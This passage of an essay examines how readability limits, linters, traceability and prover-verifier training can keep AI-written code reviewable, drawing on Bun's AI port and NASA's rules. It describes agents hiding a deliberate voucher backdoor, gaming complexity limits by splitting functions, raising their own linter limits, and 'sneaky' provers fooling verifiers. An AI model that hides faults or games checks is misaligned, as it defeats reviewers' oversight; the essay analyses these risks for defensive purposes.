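Bun's port became the main example in a public argument about whether people still have to read code. The programmer Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the result "absolutely mind blowing" and concludes more generally that AI can keep refining a complex program until it works, given proper direction and a way to verify the software. He thinks people undersell the achievement if they object that the old version of Bun made it easy by supplying the right answers.

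The results so far give him some support. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. The first stable release followed on 20 August, and *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) claims over 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3. That total covers all the team's work since 1.3, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new language. In July, Sumner gave a narrower figure of 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release but not in the new version.

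Piirainen, a developer who had built his own projects on Bun, sees the port as a test of whether agents can take over a codebase with a person "mostly directing rather than reading". Shortly before the release, he complained about six weeks of missed release dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests. In the previous month, the project's bot had made 15,800 commits (recorded sets of changes) and Sumner had made 790. Piirainen would have preferred to see the same effort put into disciplined Zig code that people understand. His figures show that people now do a small share of the work, but late releases and a long queue of pull requests are weak evidence of faults in the code.

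Dix's answer to the objection about the old version is less convincing as an argument for leaving code unread in general. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists what another team would need to repeat the port: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and money for a great deal of computing. If Bun's team stops reading its code, comprehension debt will build up until no engineer knows the codebase that well, and the next port will be harder to supervise than this one.

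The two camps also tend to have different faults in mind. A good test suite and thousands of users will usually find a crash or a wrong price that ordinary customers run into, and the team can then repair it. Both projects provide reasonable evidence for this. Neither tested whether the same checks would catch an agent that had hidden something on purpose, and the voucher example suggests they often wouldn't. A team worried about this still needs someone to read the code, or needs proofs whose specifications someone has read. It also needs someone to read every change to the tests, since the tests now determine what gets merged.

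Prisma, a company that ran the Rust version in production before its stable release, takes a position between the two. It found that the new Bun worked better for Prisma's purposes than the old one and that the code was easier to contribute to. It still wants people to audit the unsafe blocks, review the translation, and rework the awkward parts in pieces "small enough for a human to reason about".

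## Readability limits as a safety requirement

Prisma wants code in pieces that a person can reason about, and a project could enforce this as a rule. Rice's theorem implies that no reader can judge every possible program, but a reviewer has to judge only the programs that authors submit. A project can therefore require authors to submit only programs its reviewers can judge, and refuse any others without having to show that they are harmful.

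### The case for restricting the author

Ordinary review puts the burden on the reviewer. If she can't follow a change but can't name a fault in it either, she has little to object to. A readability limit moves the burden to the author, so an agent gains nothing by being confusing. The argument has four premises:

1. Reviewers can't reliably judge arbitrary code in the time they have.
2. Most tasks have a solution that reviewers can judge.
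3. Authors can rewrite a refused change at a reasonable cost.
4. A project can cheaply check whether a change falls within limits that make it possible to judge.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people missed a third of the faults in short functions they had not seen before.

Most tasks also plausibly have a readable solution. The obscure voucher function has a clear equivalent, and most of an online shop's code is no more exotic. Exceptions include the weights of a neural network, which no amount of rewriting would make readable, and code that has to run as fast as the hardware allows.

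An agent whose code is rejected for being hard to follow can often rewrite it in minutes, while a human colleague may lose a day and take offence. Needlessly rejecting an agent's code therefore does little harm compared with accepting a change that leaks customer data, so a project can reasonably set stricter readability limits for agents than for people.

The weakest premise is that a simple automatic check can identify code that reviewers can judge. Counts of lines and branches only approximate what a reader can follow, as the obscure voucher function showed. Reviewers therefore also need the right to refuse code they can't follow, even if it passes every automatic check.

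Readability limits make harmful code easier for reviewers to notice, but they don't keep it out by themselves. A function that gives a free order to anyone with a voucher for €19.13 would pass any sensible limit on length or complexity. A reviewer would quickly notice the strange number in a two-line function, but could easily miss it in a 300-line one.

### Ten rules for spacecraft code

Engineers who write safety-critical software have restricted themselves in this way for decades. Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, proposed ten rules for such code at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), where most programmers used the language C. He observed that most coding guidelines had well over 100 rules and little effect on what programmers did, largely because tools couldn't check whether anyone followed them. He wanted a set that programmers could remember and a machine could check thoroughly.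 These are some of the rules:

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| No function may call itself, directly or through other functions | A tool can work out the most memory that nested calls will need |
| Every loop needs a fixed upper limit that a tool can confirm | The program can't get stuck in a loop |
| The program may not request new memory after it has started | Programmers can't forget to release memory or use it after releasing it |
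| A function should fit on one printed page, or about 60 lines | A reader can understand and check it as a unit |
| Functions should contain at least two assertions on average | The program notices conditions that should never occur |
| Code may not use function pointers, variables that hold the function to call | A tool can tell which function will run |

The rule on loops puts the burden on the author very clearly. A loop breaks the rule if the tool can't confirm the limit, even if the loop would in fact always stop. Consider a loop that applies vouchers to an order until the customer owes nothing:

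```python
while price > 0:
    price = discounted_price(price, next_voucher())
```

If the remaining vouchers are all worth zero, this could run forever. The following version takes a list of vouchers and can't:

```python
if len(vouchers) > 10:
    raise ValueError("too many vouchers")
for voucher in vouchers:
    price = discounted_price(price, voucher)
```

The loop runs at most ten times, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the vouchers. The shop can no longer accept more than ten vouchers on one order, but that is a minor loss compared with being certain of the loop's limit.

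Another rule restricts switches that include or leave out parts of a C program at compile time. Holzmann points out that ten such switches can produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the program, each of which needs testing. His last rule requires code to pass the compiler and at least one other checking tool without any warnings. If a tool gives a mistaken warning because it can't analyze the code correctly, the programmer should rewrite the code. He reasons that many programmers have dismissed a warning as false and discovered much later that it was right for a less obvious reason.

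Holzmann reported that JPL was using the rules experimentally with encouraging results, but he gave no defect figures. NASA later described the reaction at JPL as positive, and JPL's C coding standard for mission-critical flight software cites the rules. This is reasonable evidence that engineers can work productively within strict limits, though it doesn't show how many faults the limits prevent.

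NASA's current *SWE-220* requirement limits the cyclomatic complexity of safety-critical components to 15. The project manager or a technical authority may waive the limit, but only after a review and with a written reason.

NASA's *SWE-052* requires projects to trace requirements, design, code and tests to one another in both directions. For software in the more critical classes, A to C, an engineer must be able to start from a requirement and find the design that fulfils it and the code that implements that design, or start from the code and work back. Code with no design element behind it counts as extra functionality, and the team must decide whether it is necessary and, if so, add the missing requirement.

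None of the shop's requirements call for a free order when a voucher is worth €19.13, so tracing each branch to a requirement would expose the branch that gives one. Tracing only whole functions would miss it, because the trace would correctly show only that the function implements voucher discounts. The links must also be recorded honestly, so if the agent that wrote the branch also records them, someone else has to check them.

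### Which rules a linter can enforce

The same approach gives a short set of rules for coding agents. In this example, the limits on function length and complexity come from Holzmann and NASA, and the limit on change size is invented:

| Rule | Example | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Change size | At most 300 changed lines | A check on the pull request |
| Function length | At most 60 lines | A linter |
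| Complexity | Cyclomatic complexity of at most 15 | A linter |
| Dependency direction | Pages may use services and services may use database code, but not the reverse, and pages may not skip the services | A linter that reads imports across the project |
| Formatting | Exactly what the project's formatter produces | The formatter or a linter |
| Characters | Only characters on an allowlist | A linter or a short script |
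| Traceability | Each new function names a requirement | A script can check that the requirement exists, but a person has to judge whether it fits |

An ordinary linter can't limit the size of a change because it examines the current source files without comparing them to earlier versions. But the server that hosts the project can count the changed lines and block the merge if there are too many.

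OpenAI enforces several of these rules in its million-line project. According to Lopopolo, the team divides each part of the business logic into six layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and allows dependencies in only one direction. The business logic can use shared functions such as login only through a single interface. Linters also enforce naming conventions, a standard log format, and limits on file size. Codex wrote the linters, and their error messages include instructions for agents on how to fix each violation.

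Lopopolo says that teams usually postpone this kind of structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it from the start. He mentions no limit on the size of a change, which is unsurprising in a project where human review is optional.

Dependency rules are particularly useful to a reviewer because they reduce what she has to check. If the linter guarantees that pages can't import database code, she can review a change to a page without checking whether it bypasses the service that controls access to customer records. The guarantee covers only what the linter can detect, so a page that built a database request from pieces of text might get past it.

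### When the agent sets its own limits

Böckeler (2026), in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, tested similar rules on an internal dashboard that she had rebuilt with agents. She uses "sensor" to mean any check whose result an agent can use to correct itself. She found that simple limits on function length, file length, complexity and the number of inputs to a function addressed common weaknesses in agents' code. ESLint, the linter she used, had none of these limits on by default, so teams that use it need to turn them on.

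The dependency rules worked well. Agents broke them a few times, read the error messages and corrected the code. Böckeler also had to require that every new file go in one of the planned folders, because agents sometimes created folders that the rules didn't cover.

She let agents raise a numerical limit slightly if they considered a rewrite unnecessary or impossible. They often raised the complexity limit, although they suggested good rewrites when she pressed them. She later noticed that the error message for complexity lacked the others' warning that raising the limit should be a rare exception. Better wording may therefore fix much of the problem for a cooperative agent.

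NASA requires a manager or technical authority to grant exceptions to its rule, while Böckeler's agents could grant their own. Her arrangement suits maintenance, and she found the list of exceptions a good place to start reviewing. It is less suited to safety, because an agent that wanted to avoid scrutiny could raise the limit for the code it wanted to hide, or turn off a rule for one line. A project that relies on limits for oversight should require human approval for every exception and every change to the linter's settings. OpenAI's linters raise the same issue, since the agent they restrict also wrote them.

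### A 900-line pull request

Suppose the shop's engineer asks an agent to let customers pay with gift cards, and the agent opens a pull request with 900 changed lines:

| Part of the change | Lines |
|---|---|
| Spacing changes in existing files | 330 |
| Tests | 240 |
| One function that handles the whole payment | 210 |
| Checkout page and database code | 120 |

The project applies the rules in the table above:

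1. **Characters.** An error message contains an invisible space, probably copied from a web page. The agent removes it.
2. **Formatting.** The formatter restores the usual spacing in the existing files. This removes 330 lines from the diff and leaves 570.
3. **Function length and complexity.** The payment function is 210 lines long and has a complexity of 24. The agent divides it into five functions that meet both limits, which adds 20 lines.
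4. **Dependency direction.** The checkout page reads card balances directly from the database. The agent moves this work into a service, which adds 10 lines.
5. **Traceability.** The agent can't name a requirement for a 30-line function that lets staff issue gift cards without payment. The engineer doesn't want it, so the agent deletes it.
6. **Change size.** The remaining 570 lines are still over the limit. The agent divides them into three pull requests of 180, 220 and 170 lines, which store the balances, calculate what the customer owes and update the checkout page.

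At 200 lines an hour, reading the original change carefully would have taken four and a half hours. It now takes just under three, in sittings of about an hour each. The reviewer also no longer has to search for the important lines among hundreds of spacing changes.

All three pull requests now pass every check, but the feature still has a serious fault. Nothing reduces the balance after a purchase, so a customer can spend the same gift card repeatedly. None of the rules covers balances, and each pull request looks complete on its own. Splitting the change may even have made the fault harder to notice, because the original diff contained the whole feature. One reviewer should read all three pull requests, with a description of what they should do together, and the project should test the complete feature before releasing it.

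### One function disguised as twelve

An agent can meet a limit without making its code any easier to follow. Suppose it has written a 300-line function with 35 decision points, which gives a complexity of 36. It cuts the function into twelve pieces of about 25 lines, which all read and change the same set of variables. Two of the pieces might include this:

```python
state = {}

def step_4():
    if state["card_type"] == "gift":
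        state["due"] = state["due"] - state["balance"]

def step_9():
    if state["due"] < 0:
        state["refund"] = -state["due"]
```

Each function is short and simple. But to find out whether a customer who uses a €50 gift card on a €10 order gets €40 in cash, a reader has to know which steps ran before `step_9` and what each did to `state["due"]`. She still has to understand all 300 lines together, and now she also has to work out the order in which the functions run.

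The complexity limit can't detect this because it applies to one function at a time. Each piece has two or three decision points and therefore a complexity of three or four, far below 15. Each function adds one to the total, so the twelve together have a complexity of:

**35 + 12 = 47**

The total has risen from 36 to 47 even though every function now passes.

A project can add a rule against shared variables. Holzmann requires programmers to declare data where as little of the program as possible can reach it, partly because this leaves fewer places to search when a value is wrong. The agent could respond to a rule against shared variables by passing one large bundle of values from function to function. A limit on the number of inputs wouldn't prevent this, because the bundle counts as one input.

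Agents can also produce such code without trying to evade anything. After Böckeler limited the length of files and functions, agents split the code in many useful ways, but in the user interface they also passed more and more values through a growing chain of small components. She worries that linters could create an illusion of quality, and that too many warnings could lead an agent to rewrite code needlessly.

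The pressure to game a limit probably depends on how developers use it. If a linter checks an agent's code only at submission, the agent has a few attempts to find a way around the limit. If developers also reward the model for passing the linter during training, it has many more attempts, and any trick that works may become a habit. It therefore seems wise to keep some readability checks out of training, including regular human review.

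A team can also test whether its limits help by comparing reviewers' balanced accuracy on code that meets the limits and code that doesn't. If reviewers did no better on the twelve-function version than on the original, the team would know its limits on length and complexity weren't enough.

### What the limits cost

Strict limits can make programs slower, because the fastest code is sometimes hard to read. A project can allow an exception for a small, isolated routine, keep a readable version next to it, and compare the two on many inputs, much as Bun's tests compared the Rust version with the Zig one. This works for a sorting routine, but less well for code whose correct output depends on the state of the whole shop.

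The effect on the pace of development is harder to estimate. Lopopolo says constraints let his team move fast without the design decaying, but he has no comparison with a similar team that worked without them. His constraints also don't require a person to read anything, which is the requirement that would slow the team most.

A limit on the size of each change doesn't limit the total. An agent can submit 100 pull requests of 300 lines as easily as one of 30,000. To ensure that people can read everything, a project would have to limit its output to what they have time for. If five engineers each review for six hours a week at 200 lines an hour, they can read:

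**5 × 6 × 200 = 6,000 lines a week**

That is about 26,000 lines a month. Five developers at the company that He and colleagues studied changed about 62,500 lines in April 2026, so a rule requiring every line to be read would have cut their output by more than half.

Rachel Laycock of Thoughtworks rejects such a rule in an essay in Fowler's *Recent Changes* (2026). She argues that if agents write ten times as much code and every line has to wait for a senior engineer to review it, the company will mostly get a backlog of unreviewed code. She wants engineers to agree on the design before anyone writes code, turn the important constraints into automatic checks, and keep human review for exceptions. These include changes that cross a security boundary, could affect much of the system, or leave the team unsure.

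Her proposal is compatible with readability limits if the project applies them most strictly to the code that people will read. NASA similarly limits complexity only in safety-critical components. The shop could require small changes, short functions and a human reader for code that handles payments and customer data, and use looser rules for a page that displays opening hours. Someone other than the agent has to decide which code is sensitive, and dependency rules have to prevent the rest of the program from accessing the sensitive code's internals directly.

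Some limits may also save time later. The programmer Steve Yegge, whom Fowler quotes, says models will eventually build systems that they can't understand or maintain unless someone strictly limits the systems' size. One model had struggled for a week with a system it had built for him, though he expected its successor to manage. This is only one programmer's experience, but it suggests that a project without limits could become unreadable to agents as well as people.

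### Rules for people and rules for models

A 300-line limit on pull requests may help a monitor model less than it helps a person, who tires after an hour of reading, because a model can process thousands of lines in minutes. The limit could even do harm if the monitor sees only one diff at a time, since it would miss two-thirds of a feature split evenly across three pull requests. Such a monitor should receive all three together or have access to the repository.

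Names may need more attention than length, since false names misled some models in the obfuscation experiments. A linter can enforce a naming format, but it can't verify that a function called `check_balance` checks a balance.

Many readability rules probably help both people and agents. Böckeler argues that tangled code hinders agents much as it does people, because they look in the wrong place, overlook existing functions and have to load more text for each task. *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents* similarly claims that an automatic measure of code structure can guide agents and keep code comprehensible to people. Some evidence also suggests that asking for simpler code helps a weaker model monitor the result.

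Holzmann designed his rules to help both people and checking tools. Limiting each function to one page mainly helps people, while banning function pointers mainly helps the tools. A project that uses a monitor model could follow his example by testing whether each rule helps that model, and repeating the test when it changes models.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Limits act on code that an agent has already written. Developers could also train a model to produce answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at OpenAI to do this with grade-school maths problems. The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge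 each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier accepts.
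3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original state.

The prover's reward depends on *V′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If *V′* is above zero:

**reward = +V′ if the solution fits the role, −V′ if it doesn't**

Any other solution gets −1. A wrong solution with a *V′* of 0.8 therefore earns 0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful one. The verifier learns from the increasingly subtle mistakes produced in the sneaky role, so merely sounding right isn't enough in the helpful role.

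Kirchner and colleagues wanted the game to produce two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. They proved that an idealised version of the game has a particular type of stable outcome exactly when both properties are achievable, but real language models only approximate this.

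Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved problems more accurately, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often. The improvement in people's judgments is encouraging because only the small verifier had taken part in training. People also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, although the researchers warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

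Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause, but the result is a reason not to assume that training with the most capable available verifier will make a model's writing readable to people.

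The legible model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the legible model's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%, a tax of about 20 percentage points.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work. In their February 2026 paper, one model, the solver, learns only to get the right answer. Another, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator trains the verifier by arguing for wrong answers. The researchers tested this on similar maths problems:

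| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the advantage because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, their version of that game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which could also have lowered its accuracy. They used small, old models. They also ran no test with people, so their claim that the translations are more legible rests on their own impression that the text became shorter and better organised.

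Neither experiment tested code. Kirchner and colleagues used an efficient but cryptic sorting routine to illustrate why legibility matters, but left coding to future work. Moving the solver-translator method to code would also make it harder to check that the two versions agree. For maths, a program can compare the final numbers, but two programs agree only if they behave the same on every input, which tests can't usually establish. If the shop ran the solver's fast version and showed the reviewer the translator's readable one, the reviewer could approve code that behaves differently from the code being run.

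As with code that a model has tidied, it is safer to run the readable version and discard the original. The shop would lose any speed the solver gained by writing obscure code, but keep any good idea that the translation preserved.

Researchers have also trained models to write code using feedback from a formal verifier, as in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025). This training favours correct code, but correct code may still be hard to read. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) guards against gaming by auditing the submitted code and letting the audit overrule the verifier.

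### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, but it doesn't require readable source code. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, but not writing software in general. If an agent wrote part of a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, Article 14 would require that the people using the system be able to oversee its rankings. How easily an engineer could follow its source code would matter only indirectly. Article 74 lets regulators demand the source code of a high-risk system in limited circumstances, but it doesn't say how readable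 the code has to be.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to build secure digital products, document them and deal with vulnerabilities. Readable code would help with all of this, but the Act sets no readability standard. No other general law in the EU or the United States appears to set one.

According to NASA, the international technical standards ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62304 for medical-device software require coding guidelines that keep complexity low. These standards aren't laws, but regulators and customers may expect companies to follow them. NASA likewise makes its own limits a condition of work on its projects.

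Some software licences also offer limited protection. The GNU General Public License, a common open-source licence, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". A company that distributes a program under this licence must share the source, and a deliberately scrambled copy doesn't qualify. But if an agent wrote the program in an obscure style from the start, the obscure file may well be the preferred form, and sharing it would satisfy the licence.
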